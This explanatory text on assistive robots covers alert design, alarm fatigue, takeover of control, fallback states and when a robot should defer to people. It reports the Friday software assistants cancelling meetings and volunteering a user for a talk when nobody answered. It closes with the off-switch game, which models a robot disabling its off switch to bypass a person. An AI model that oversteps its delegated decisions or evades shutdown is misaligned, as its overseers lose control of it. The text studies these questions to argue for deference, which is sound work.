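An announcement every 5 seconds suits a short walk with the robot out of sight. Over a half-hour meal, it would produce 360 announcements about a fork the woman can already see. For a meal, it would be better to announce changes and give the status whenever she asks.

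The amount of explanation people want may also depend on the level of autonomy. In the table-setting experiment that Gutman reported, the screen sometimes showed only what the arm was doing, such as bringing a plate, and sometimes also showed why. Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots* that participants seemed to want more information when the arm worked by itself and less when they chose each item. That makes sense, since someone who has just asked for a plate knows why it is coming. However, this is only an impression from 14 people, and the amount of information on its own made little difference to what the researchers measured. A reasonable default is for the robot to announce its current action, give the reason on request, and volunteer the reason when it does something nobody asked for.

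### What an alert must contain

An alert reaches someone who was busy with something else and may not have seen the robot for ten minutes. It should contain five things:

1. what happened
2. what the robot is doing now
3. what it needs, and from whom
4. by when
5. what it will do otherwise

Hospital alerts have contained much less. In the children's hospital that Bonafide, Lin and colleagues studied in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), most clinical alarms sent the nurse a text message with the room number and the word "monitor". The nurse couldn't tell from the message whether the child was in danger or a sensor had slipped.

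Suppose the feeding arm loses sight of the woman's mouth while it holds a bite in front of her, and that her name is Ruth. A bad alert on the caregiver's phone would be:

*Feeding robot: error 14. Attention required.*

A good one would be:

*The feeding arm can't see Ruth's mouth. It has stopped with the fork 10 cm from her face. Marie, please check on her within 2 minutes. After that, the arm will back away along the path it came and stay off until you restart it.*

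Marie can now decide whether to dry her hands first. The deadline helps only if it is accurate, because if every alert is marked as immediate, she can't tell which of two to answer first. If the designers can't write the fifth item, they haven't decided what the robot does when nobody comes.

The name matters because when several people share responsibility, each can easily assume that someone else will respond. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 staff at three Swedish hospitals for *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*. Almost all of them felt that the whole team was responsible for alarms, and one physician described colleagues who did not react because they thought the beeping was someone else's problem. The same could happen in a household with a daughter, a paid carer and a remote operator. The alert should go to one person first, and the others should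 be able to see whether that person has accepted it.

Ruth needs her own version of the alert, or she will be left facing a motionless fork while the robot notifies Marie in the kitchen. If the robot says, "I've stopped because I can't see your mouth. Please turn towards me," Ruth may solve the problem before Marie has to get up.

### Why most alerts can be false

When failures are rare, a detector that seems good can still raise mostly false alerts. Suppose 2 per cent of bites fail, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good bites. Of 1,000 bites, 20 fail and 980 succeed. The detector flags 19 of the failures and 49 of the successes, so only 19 of its 68 alerts, about 28 per cent, are real.

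In general, if p is the share of bites that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches, and e the share of good bites it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·e)

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Situation | Real alerts per 1,000 bites | False alerts per 1,000 bites | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 49 | 28% |
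| Detector catches every failure | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Detector wrongly flags only 1% of good bites | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Robot improves, and only 0.5% of bites fail | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The result depends heavily on the number of false alerts and hardly at all on catching the last few failures. The bottom row shows that as the robot gets better at feeding, each alert is less likely to be real, because there are fewer real failures but just as many false alerts. At 30 bites a meal, the original detector would call Marie about twice per dinner, and most of those calls would be false alerts.

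To reduce unnecessary alerts, the arm can wait briefly after stopping and call somebody only if the problem lasts. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A delay is the wrong choice when standing still is dangerous, as for a wheelchair halfway across a road. A second sensor can also filter out false alerts, provided it fails for different reasons from the first. Two programs that read the same camera, for example, will both be wrong in the same glare. A robot can also learn from experience which alerts lead to useful help, as the walking robot's network did.

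### What false alarms do to the people who answer

Most of the evidence on repeated false alarms comes from studies of nurses. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* defines alarm fatigue as a loss of sensitivity to alarms, which can make staff respond late or not at all.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 87.1 per cent in intensive care and 99.0 per cent on the general ward were not actionable. The researchers then measured how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. The table gives these times in minutes.

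| Non-actionable alarms from the same child in the past 2 hours | Intensive care, modelled time | Ward, modelled time | Ward, half of alarms answered within | Ward, three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

Modelled response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. The last two columns suggest that the slowdown was uneven across alarms. After 80 false alarms, ward nurses still answered half of the alarms as quickly as before, but a quarter of the alarms waited nearly an hour. Only 58 alarms fall in that row, so the figure is rough. Still, a caregiver's usual response time may be a poor guide to whether an alert will go unanswered.

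A larger study at the same hospital complicates this. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, it covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours, and accounted for several influences on response time at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, yet the number of false alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Nurses came in 5.5 minutes if the child's earlier alarms had needed intervention, and in 10.7 minutes if they had not. They reached alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes. They took 11.7 minutes when family was in the room, against 6.3 otherwise, perhaps because they expected the family to call them. A remote operator who knows that Marie is at home might also respond more slowly.

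Nurses in this study seem to have judged how likely an alarm was to be real and serious, which is a sensible way to treat a signal that is nearly always false. Swedish figures from Johansson and colleagues fit that reading. Across 396,011 alarms in two months, staff confirmed severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and milder ones in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to severe alarms by one second, while only about five extra slowed the response to milder ones by the same amount. Confirming an alarm is not the same as checking the patient, and these staff were usually within earshot. Even so, people who can tell serious alarms from minor ones appear able to keep responding quickly to the serious ones as alarms become more frequent.

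Silencing alerts is the other danger. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure fell. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. A mute button on a home robot should therefore silence one alert for a limited time, not all alerts indefinitely.

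None of these studies involved a caregiver and a robot. Two false alerts per dinner are far fewer than 80 in two hours, but a caregiver at home has no colleague who might respond instead.

### A detector that warned too often outside the simulator

The 95 and 5 per cent in the feeding example would have to come from tests, and simulated tests can mislead. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, provide a medical example, a robot that pushes and turns a guidewire through the veins of the head, a route for placing a brain-computer interface in people with severe paralysis. A separate program estimates the chance that the attempt will fail within the next 20 control steps and shows a warning when it reaches 50 per cent.

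In 1,000 simulated attempts, on two routes through two sets of veins, the program detected 99.3 to 100 per cent of failures, typically about 3 seconds ahead. It gave false warnings in 0.8 to 6.7 per cent of successful attempts. The real robot was then tested under X-ray in printed plastic veins, and 14 of 20 runs succeeded. The estimated risk rose before the failures, but it also rose during successful runs. On one route its average stayed above the warning threshold for much of the later part, and on the other it climbed to between 40 and 60 per cent. Robertshaw and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the physical runs, and there were only five runs for each combination of route and veins, too few for such a rate to mean much.

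They attribute the excess warnings to a shift in the data. The program had learned to recognise trouble from simulated runs, and the real set-up differed in how the wire moved, in timing, and in the coordinates taken from the X-ray images. Successful simulated attempts took 10 to 13 seconds on average, and the simulation ended every attempt after a minute at most. The real robot was slower, and its successful runs averaged 85 to 188 seconds. A wire that had barely moved since the last step, or an attempt still under way after a minute, would have been a sign of failure in the simulator but was normal with the real robot. The experiment did not establish how much each difference contributed.

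A feeding robot could fail the same way. If simulated diners open their mouths promptly, the robot will register a real diner's slow chewing and rests between bites as repeated failures. If the share of good bites wrongly flagged rose from 5 to 50 per cent, fewer than 4 per cent of alerts would indicate a real failure.

The remedy is to measure the detector's performance where it will be used. It could run without sending alerts for the first 30 meals while someone records which bites fail, and the designers could then use those records to set the threshold. Thirty meals would include about 900 bites, enough for a good estimate of the false alert rate, but only about 18 failures, too few to estimate reliably how many the detector misses.

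### Ranking alerts by harm and speed

IEC 60601-1-8, an international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, ranks alarms by how bad the harm would be if nobody responded and how soon it would come. Many home robots fall outside the standard, but its method works for them too.

Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which gives the reasoning behind the ranking, puts "immediate" harm at seconds to several minutes, as when the heart stops, and "prompt" harm at several to many minutes, as with high or low blood pressure. "Delayed" harm comes later still. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*, which describes a hospital system that uses the same classes, defines them by the chance to react. Immediate harm can develop before people usually have time to correct the problem by hand, while prompt harm usually leaves enough time. The standard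 combines the answers as follows:

| If nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

It does not assign priorities to particular events, as BSI's *Medical electrical equipment general requirements for basic safety and essential performance* points out, so the manufacturer has to do that. Here is how three events at home might come out:

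| Event | Harm | Onset | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth chokes on a bite | Death | Immediate | High |
| A mobile robot finds the evening dose of a heart medicine still in its box | Possibly irreversible injury | Delayed | Medium |
| The feeding arm has stopped with the fork on the plate, and dinner is getting cold | Discomfort | Delayed | Low, or no alarm |

An alert can't be the only protection when harm can come before people have time to act, as in the first event. There, the arm has to withdraw by itself at once, and the alert has to reach someone in the house, because a remote operator can phone an ambulance but can't clear her airway.

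The second depends on what is in the box. A forgotten vitamin tablet would rank low, so a robot that treats all medicines alike will rank some of them wrongly.

Whether an alert reaches the supervisor matters as well as its rank. The 2020 amendment to the standard, IEC (2020), separates systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from those that only provide information. An ordinary phone notification belongs to the second kind because the phone may be off or in another room, so it is adequate for the cold dinner but not for the choking.

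### The same knife in two places

An alert with a fixed priority can't reflect the circumstances. In *See Something, Say Something* (Oza, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a patrolling robot adjusted its messages to the scene. One program captioned the camera picture, and a language model then rated the risk from 0 to 10. A knife in a kitchen where someone was preparing food got a low rating, and the robot made a calm remark to people nearby without sounding an alarm. A knife near a person in a corridor got a high rating, and the robot gave an urgent spoken warning, sounded an alarm and emailed the authorities. The comparison system treated every knife as a high risk.

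Over more than 60 runs in a university building, the robot identified hazards correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the comparison system. In 82 per cent of cases, its wording and tone matched what the researchers had planned for the situation. People who watched both systems gave the graded system a trust score of 82 per cent, and 78 per cent of them preferred it.

These results don't fully support the paper's claims. Oza and colleagues say the method could lead to faster responses, but the participants were bystanders who did not have to act, so the study didn't measure response times. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how much they trusted the comparison system, so the 82 per cent figure has no baseline. The comparison system was also easy to beat, and Oza and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule, with knives low in the kitchen and high in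 the corridor, would have been a fairer comparison.

In every reported run, the alarm sounded only at ratings of 5 or more. This shows that the alarm followed the rating, but it doesn't show whether the rating was right. If the model wrongly rates a hazard at 3, the robot makes a calm remark instead of sounding the alarm.

The whole process took about 12 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the language model. A wheelchair moving at 0.4 metres per second covers almost 5 metres in that time. Simple, fast software should therefore stop the robot, and the language model can word the alert afterwards. In a home, the risk depends as much on who is present as on the room. A knife on the kitchen counter is ordinary while Marie is cooking, but it may be a hazard if she has gone out and someone with dementia picks it up.

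### Sound, light, speech and screen

The older alarms in the medical standard were five-note melodies, which people found hard to learn and recognise, according to *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*. Their 2020 replacements, described in *Re-Sounding Alarms*, use a sound that resembles its subject to identify the source of the trouble, then one, three or ten notes to signal low, medium or high urgency. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* notes that spoken warnings can do better still, but a manufacturer who uses them must show that they outperform the standard's own sounds before claiming to comply.

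Users can understand speech without training if it is in the right language. Most participants in the first corridor experiment wanted Hebrew instead of English. But they were healthy people with no hearing or vision impairment, so their preference for a voice is weak evidence of what users with such impairments would want. For those users, the choices below are based on the impairment, not on trials with robots.

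| Person | Likely to fail | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Hard of hearing | Speech or beeps from another room | A vibrating wristband and a flashing light, with large text |
| Low vision | A coloured light or small screen | Speech, and a different sound for each priority |
| Colour-blind | Red for stopped, green for moving | A steady light against a flashing one, or a symbol |
| Trouble understanding language after a stroke | Spoken or written sentences | A picture of what to do |
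| Dementia | Abstract beeps, long explanations | One short request in a familiar voice, with technical alerts going only to the caregiver |
| Cannot turn the head | A screen beside the robot | Speech, or a light within view |

Using two channels is safer than using one, as long as both carry the same message. Beeping also affects people who can't do anything about it, and several of the Swedish staff thought that patients with dementia suffered most from the constant alarms. A loud alarm next to a person being fed could startle her into jerking her head towards the fork, so Marie should get the loud alarm and Ruth the quiet one.

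### When the user does not believe the alert

Some alerts contradict what a person is sure of. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon discusses the Care-O-bot, a mobile home robot that can alert someone that the oven has been left on but relies on them to switch it off. If the person thinks "I didn't leave the oven on" and carries on reading, the alert has achieved nothing. People who find such a robot irritating may also ignore its prompts or turn it off.

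The disbelief may be reasonable. If only 28 per cent of a robot's alerts are real, a person who doubts every alert will usually be right. A louder alert gives them no more reason to believe it, but evidence might. A useful alert would show a live picture of the dial and read "The oven is on and has been for 40 minutes. Please look at it." It should not say who turned the oven on, because the robot may not know and the person will want to dispute it. The person also needs to be able to reply "I've checked, it's off". That reply either reveals a false alarm or, if the sensor still reads 180 degrees, lets the caregiver see both the reply and the reading.

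Menon suggests that a robot should keep track of its standing with the user. When that standing falls too low, the robot should delay, soften or drop alerts that aren't critical to safety, such as an offer of food or drink, so that the user will still listen to a warning about the oven. This is sensible for a robot that talks too much, but the line between routine and critical depends on the person. Brian Marquis, for example, may need his robot's reminders to eat and drink. Before letting the robot drop an alert, designers should ask what would happen if nobody acted on it for a day.

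## How should control pass to a person, and what if nobody answers?

A robot is still in control after it sends an alert. When Marie reads on her phone that the feeding arm can't detect Ruth's mouth, the robot has to keep the arm safe until Marie has reached Ruth, understood the problem and taken over. The table shows one such transfer, with illustrative times.

| Time | Step | What happens | Who controls the arm |
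|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Detection | Steam from the soup fogs the camera, and the software loses sight of Ruth's mouth | Robot |
| 0.2 s | Immediate safe action | The arm stops | Robot, which may now only hold still or back away |
| 1 s | Alert | Ruth hears a short explanation and Marie gets a message | Robot, holding still |
| 12 s | Acknowledgement | Marie taps "I'm coming" | Robot, holding still |
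| 40 s | Grasp of the situation | Marie stands beside Ruth and notices the fogged lens | Robot, holding still |
| 45 s | Takeover | Marie presses the takeover button on the arm's joystick | Robot, until the controller accepts Marie's commands |
| 46 s | Confirmation | The display changes to "Marie steers" | Marie |
| 90 s | Return | Marie has moved the fork aside and wiped the lens. She hands control back, and Ruth says yes to the next bite | Robot, within its authorised level |

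Marie's tap at 12 seconds means only that she has read the message. If the software treated it as a takeover, nobody would control the arm for the next half minute. The tap should stop the alert from going to other people, but the robot's deadline should keep running, because Marie may be held up on the way.

When Marie takes over, the controller has to switch from the planner's commands to hers. If it drops the planner's commands too early, nothing controls the arm, and if it keeps them too long, they conflict with Marie's. The controller should also wait until her joystick is at rest before passing control, because the arm will jump if she is already pushing the stick.

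Handing control back to the robot is easy to get wrong because the person may have changed things. If Marie moved the plate 10 centimetres while she had control, the robot's old plan would drive the fork into the table. Bustamante, Quere and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised Autonomy in Robotic Assistance*, trace this problem to a 1997 argument that a robot cannot know how its surroundings change while a person is in control. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation*, a review of remotely steered robots, still lists updating the robot's model of the scene while a person is steering as an open research problem. The robot should therefore look at the scene again before it offers to continue.

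### How fast people take over

The most detailed measurements of takeover times come from driving research. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people in a driving simulator take back control of a self-driving car when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were slower and less consistent when they had been reading a newspaper. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

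A wheelchair moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 0.8 to 10 metres in that range of times. These drivers were also already seated, facing the road, with the controls in front of them. A caregiver in another room or a remote operator who has not yet connected will probably need longer. An assistive robot should therefore reach a safe condition before it prompts anyone to take over.

### Lowering and raising autonomy

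A simple rule would let the robot lower its own autonomy at once but require a person's consent to raise it. Users' preferences are part of the case for this rule. In interviews and home observations for a robot arm project described in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), people wanted to be in control of robotic aids at all times and were wary of failures by fully autonomous robots. They would lose some of that control if the robot raised its own autonomy, but lowering it seems only to give them more.

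But lowering autonomy is dangerous when nobody is ready to do the work the robot gives up:

- A wheelchair is keeping itself in the middle of a narrow ramp. If it switches to plain joystick control, a user with a tremor may steer it over the edge.
- A wheelchair with automatic stopping uses the distance rule described earlier, which lowers autonomy after 3 seconds of open space. To a laser that scans horizontally, a staircase going down looks like open space, so the chair would remove the protection just before the user needs it.
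- A lifting robot has raised someone halfway out of bed. If it hands the lift to a caregiver who isn't holding the person, the person may fall.

The rule that every increase in the robot's autonomy requires consent also has exceptions. If Ruth starts to choke, the arm should draw the fork away even if Marie is steering it. Automatic stopping likewise overrides the user's joystick without asking each time.

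The rule works better if it separates stopping from handing over control. A robot doesn't need to ask before it stops or enters a state that people have agreed on in advance. It should hand control only to a person who has accepted it. It needs consent before it takes over a decision or movement from a person, unless the movement is a protective one the user has already agreed to.

### Switching in the middle of a task

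Users of EDAN, a wheelchair with a robotic arm and a five-fingered hand, can consent to more autonomy with a single button press. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built it for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers it with a joystick or with skin sensors that detect faint muscle activity (Vogel, Hagengruber and colleagues, 2020, *EDAN*). Both give a three-dimensional command. A trigger signal selects which movements the command controls, and a switch at the head changes between the arm and the wheelchair. A central program tracks whether commands come from the user or from software, and whether they go to the arm, the wheelchair, the tablet or nowhere.

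Three dimensions are too few to steer a whole arm and hand directly, so EDAN uses shared control templates. A template divides a task into phases and gives the user's command a different meaning in each. To pour a drink, the user first moves the bottle towards the mug. Once the bottle is close enough, the template moves to the next phase, and later the same joystick movements tilt the bottle. The template also limits the tilt so the drink doesn't spill. The user controls the speed and decides whether to continue.

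Bustamante and colleagues added a program that can produce the same three-dimensional commands. When the user presses a button, the program takes over from whatever point the user has reached:

1. It generates a set of possible commands, each pointing in a different direction.
2. It calculates where each would take the bottle under the template's rules.
3. It picks the command that brings the bottle closest to the next phase, for example by reducing the distance to the mug or increasing the tilt.
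4. It sends that command to the template and starts again, searching more narrowly while the best commands agree and more widely when they don't.

The transition is smooth because the user and the program share one description of the action, a template that records which phase the task is in and applies the same limits whoever is steering. If autonomous work used a separate system, the robot would have to translate the half-finished task into another form and compute a full motion plan, which can take a long time. It would have to translate the task again to hand it back.

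The user can stop the program with a click at any time, and control also returns to them when the task is finished. EDAN ignores the user's motion commands while the program is steering, so a user who wants to nudge the bottle to the left must take back control first.

In tests, the program poured successfully in 44 of 45 attempts, grasped and released a bottle in 14 of 15, and opened a drawer in 15 of 15. It took 5.7 seconds on average to approach the mug and pour, compared with 7.1 for an expert, one of the researchers, who had no motor impairment. Their speeds did not reliably differ in the other two phases. The speed comparison included only successful attempts.

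The attempts measured how well the program does a task more than how well people cope with switching. In every one, an experimenter pressed the button at the start of the trial. Bustamante and colleagues demonstrated a switch partway through a grasp but did not run a user study. They also found that the program often failed if it took over with the arm in an awkward position, because the arm could not reach far enough or would hit itself. The program also did not avoid obstacles unrelated to the task. Before accepting control, such a robot should therefore check whether it can finish the task from where the user has left the arm.

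### Fallback states

If nobody takes over, the robot needs a fallback state, which it enters when it should not continue. Stopping, the obvious choice, is safe only in some situations.

| Situation | What could go wrong if the robot just stops | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair on a flat floor indoors | Usually nothing | Stop with the brakes on |
| Wheelchair halfway across a road | A car may hit it | Go on slowly to the nearest clear kerb, then stop |
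| Fork in front of a face | The person can't lean away from it | Stop, then back away along the path it came |
| Fork in a mouth | A rigid fork may injure someone who coughs or turns her head | Let the arm yield to her movements and draw the fork straight out |
| Person half lifted | The person may slip or be in pain | Lower the person slowly onto the bed or chair, and hold if the way down is blocked |
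| Bottle tilted over a mug | It keeps pouring | Turn the bottle upright, then stop |
| Home robot in a doorway | It blocks the way out | Move aside, then stop |

In every row except the top one, the robot has to move by itself to become safe, so the people responsible for it must authorise that movement in advance, even if they would not let the robot finish the task alone. A proposed mandatory fallback sequence would also have to allow for these differences between tasks.

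The fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. An arm with a fogged camera can still back away by retracing the joint positions it has just recorded. It needs force or torque sensors to yield to Ruth's movements, which is one reason to use an arm like EDAN's, with torque sensors in its joints. A lifting robot needs brakes that hold when the power fails.

### What an office assistant did when nobody answered

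Much of the theory about unanswered requests comes from office software. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe a system that they and their colleagues used for more than six months at the University of Southern California. Each person had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk.

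An early version learned from its user's choices when to decide by itself and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted alone. This led to some memorable failures:

- Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples.
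- When a user didn't answer in time, Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- It postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, or about four hours in all.
- It volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after too broad a rule and an unanswered question.

After five minutes without a reply, the program made decisions it had referred to a person because the person was better placed to make them, and the silence had not made the program any better at deciding. The repeated postponements had a different cause. Each was reasonable by itself, but Friday did not plan ahead and account for their combined effect.

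Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of moves written as letters. In H(5)A, the human (H) has five minutes to decide, and then the software agent (A) decides. D stands for a change of arrangements that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. In H(5)DH(10)A, the human gets five minutes, the software postpones the meeting, and the human gets ten more minutes before the software decides.

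The comparison of strategies uses estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how likely each is to answer by a given time, and the drawbacks of both the delay and getting more time. No strategy was best in every situation. Users at their desks answered in five minutes on average, but those who got the question on a handheld device took an hour, so a strategy that suited one setting could fail badly in the other. Extra time helped most when the chance of an answer was moderate, because a very low chance meant that no answer came even with more time, while a very high chance meant that one would have come soon anyway.

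The software should take a decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the person's better judgement. If the chance of an answer stays the same and the harm from waiting doesn't grow faster over time, that point may never come, in which case the software should leave the decision with the person indefinitely.

Users also wanted to set some limits themselves. The researchers let them forbid certain actions or require that certain decisions always come to them. In an assistive robot, the authorised autonomy level sets limits of this kind.

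### A deadline for the feeding arm

Here is how such a calculation might work for Ruth's dinner. The arm has stopped with a bite in front of her face and has asked for help. Assume that:

- answers arrive at a rate of 0.5 a minute, so the average wait is 2 minutes
- the expected loss is 5 units if the robot acts alone and 0.5 if a person decides
- waiting costs 0.5t units per minute at minute t, because Ruth finds it increasingly tiring to sit facing the fork

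Waiting one more minute brings an answer at a rate of 0.5, and each answer saves 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 units. The benefit of waiting is therefore 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 units per minute. After 1 minute, waiting costs only 0.5 units per minute, so it is worthwhile. The cost catches up with the benefit when

0.5 × 4.5 = 0.5t

which gives t = 4.5 minutes. By then somebody will have answered in about 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, the robot should stop waiting.

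That calculation assumes that the only alternative to waiting is to act alone. The arm can also back away and stay off until somebody restarts it. Suppose this fallback costs 2.5 units, because Ruth loses the bite and Marie has to set up the arm again. An answer now saves only 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 units, so waiting pays until

0.5 × 2 = 0.5t

or t = 2 minutes. This is the deadline in the alert that Marie received. The expected losses, including the cost of waiting, are:

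| What the robot does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Acts alone at once | 5.0 |
| Waits for an answer, however long it takes | 2.5 |
| Backs away at once | 2.5 |
| Waits up to 4.5 minutes, then acts alone | 2.3 |
| Waits up to 2 minutes, then backs away | 1.8 |

A good fallback shortens the wait, lowers the expected loss and keeps the robot within its authorised level. If the loss from backing away were 0.5 units or less, the arm should back away immediately and ask afterwards.

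The weakest assumption is that the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, but a long silence suggests that nobody is there. If there is a one-in-five chance that Marie has gone out, the best deadline falls from 2 minutes to about 1 minute 20 seconds. The cost figures are also guesses, so designers should try several values and check whether the same plan is still best.

Once the fork is back on the plate, waiting does much less harm, and that harm grows slowly, so the robot can leave the decision to people for much longer. But Ruth still needs her dinner, so the alert should stay open and go to someone else if Marie doesn't come.

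### From the user to relatives to a control centre

DLR has worked on such a chain of helpers for EDAN and for Rollin' Justin, a two-armed home robot. In DLR's *Assistance technologies for people in need of care and people with disabilities*, relatives can steer the robots with a phone or tablet, and professionals can help from a care control centre. In DLR's *Robots for people in need of care* (2022), the centre's trained caregivers step in only for unusual or difficult tasks. They steer the robot with HUG, a device whose two robotic arms measure their movements and let them feel the forces on the robot.

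Parts of this arrangement exist. Vogel, Leidner and colleagues (2020) report in *An Ecosystem for Heterogeneous Robotic Assistants in Caregiving* that they had implemented the ecosystem's core functions, from autonomous operation to remote steering, on prototypes. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* reports smooth switching from autonomous work to remote steering, and from one remotely steered robot to another. In the caregiving tests, however, the software could assist the operator only with objects already known to the system. Elsewhere in Germany, the Teleskoop project has brought a robot steered by care staff into private homes, according to Hannover Messe's *Care staff control humanoid telerobots for the first time* (2025).

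Remote takeover also depends on the connection. In a DLR experiment on repairing satellites, operators could still grasp a target with a round-trip delay of 270 milliseconds and 24 per cent of the data lost. With that delay, a feeding robot's fork moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 2.7 centimetres before even an instant response from the operator took effect. The operator should therefore move the fork very slowly near a person's face, and the arm should stop by itself if the connection drops.

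DLR describes professional help from a control centre as a vision, and its project description gives no time limit for passing a request to the next helper. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) proposes a procedure for choosing helpers in the same room. The robot first asks the person who gave it the last command, or otherwise the person closest to it, and removes anyone who does not help from its list. The study separately timed how long people took to start moving towards the robot and to finish helping. A robot needs a time limit for each, because someone who sets off quickly may still fail to solve the problem.

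For Ruth, the two minutes could be divided like this:

Ruth (20 seconds) → Marie (60 seconds) → remote operator (40 seconds) → back away

If Marie acknowledges the alert, the request stays with her, but the arm still backs away after two minutes unless she has taken over. This sequence is too slow for an emergency such as choking, when the alert should go simultaneously to everyone who can help.

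### One supervisor, several robots

The remote operator's 40 seconds are realistic only if the operator is free. DLR built its control centre to supervise several robots across Bavaria. *The SMiLE Control Center for Robotic Tele-Healthcare Assistance* describes an assistant there who can steer them individually, but several robots may need help at once.

A simple queue gives an idea of the effect. Suppose each robot raises an alert every 30 minutes on average, at random, and each alert takes the operator about 2 minutes. If ρ is the share of time for which the operator is busy, the average wait before the operator starts on an alert is

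wait = 2 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Five robots raise 10 alerts an hour, which take 20 minutes in total to handle, so ρ is one third and the average wait is 1 minute. Doubling the number of robots to ten raises ρ to two thirds and the average wait to 4 minutes.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait if waiting robots raise no new alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1 min | 0.6 min |
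| 10 | 67% | 4 min | 1.9 min |
| 12 | 80% | 8 min | 2.8 min |
| 14 | 93% | 28 min | 3.9 min |

The simple formula overestimates the wait for a small fleet because it includes further alerts from robots already waiting for help. The right-hand column corrects this. In both columns, the average wait grows faster than the number of robots, but averages don't show how often waits are long. By the simple formula, 27 per cent of alerts wait more than 40 seconds with five robots, and 60 per cent with ten.

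Real alerts also cluster. The failure detector described earlier raised about two alerts during a half-hour dinner, or one every 15 minutes. Five such robots feeding people at the same hour would keep the operator as busy as the ten robots in the table. A centre that copes in mid-afternoon may therefore fall behind at six o'clock, when a missed alert is more likely to involve a robot holding a fork near someone's face.

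Cutting false alerts helps as much as hiring staff. If better detectors halve the number of alerts, ten robots put no more load on the operator than five did before. Moving urgent alerts to the front of the queue also helps. With ten robots, if one alert in ten is urgent, the average wait for urgent alerts falls from 4 minutes to about 1.4, while the others wait 4.3 minutes on average. An urgent alert still has to wait for the operator to finish with the current robot, unless that robot can safely hold still.

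The control centre could also send each robot the current waiting time for an operator. If the operator won't be free within the 40 seconds allowed for an answer, the feeding arm should skip the wait and back away from Ruth's face sooner.

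## When should the robot defer to a person who may be wrong?

When Ruth says no to a bite, the feeding arm holds still, and when Marie takes the joystick, the arm follows her commands. Either can be wrong, Ruth if she misheard the question and Marie if she misjudges the distance to Ruth's mouth. But Ruth knows things the camera can't show, such as that she is full, that the potato is too salty, or that she wants to finish her story first. The case for deference is that her answer gives the robot information about her wishes that it can't get by itself.

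### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into a small mathematical model. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action, which is worth U to her, and U may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
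- It can announce the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

She knows U, while the robot has only an estimate. If she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting for her decision then keeps every positive value of U and replaces every negative one with zero. This is never worse than acting alone, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

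Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The two main options are then worth, on average:

acting alone = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting for a faultless person = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

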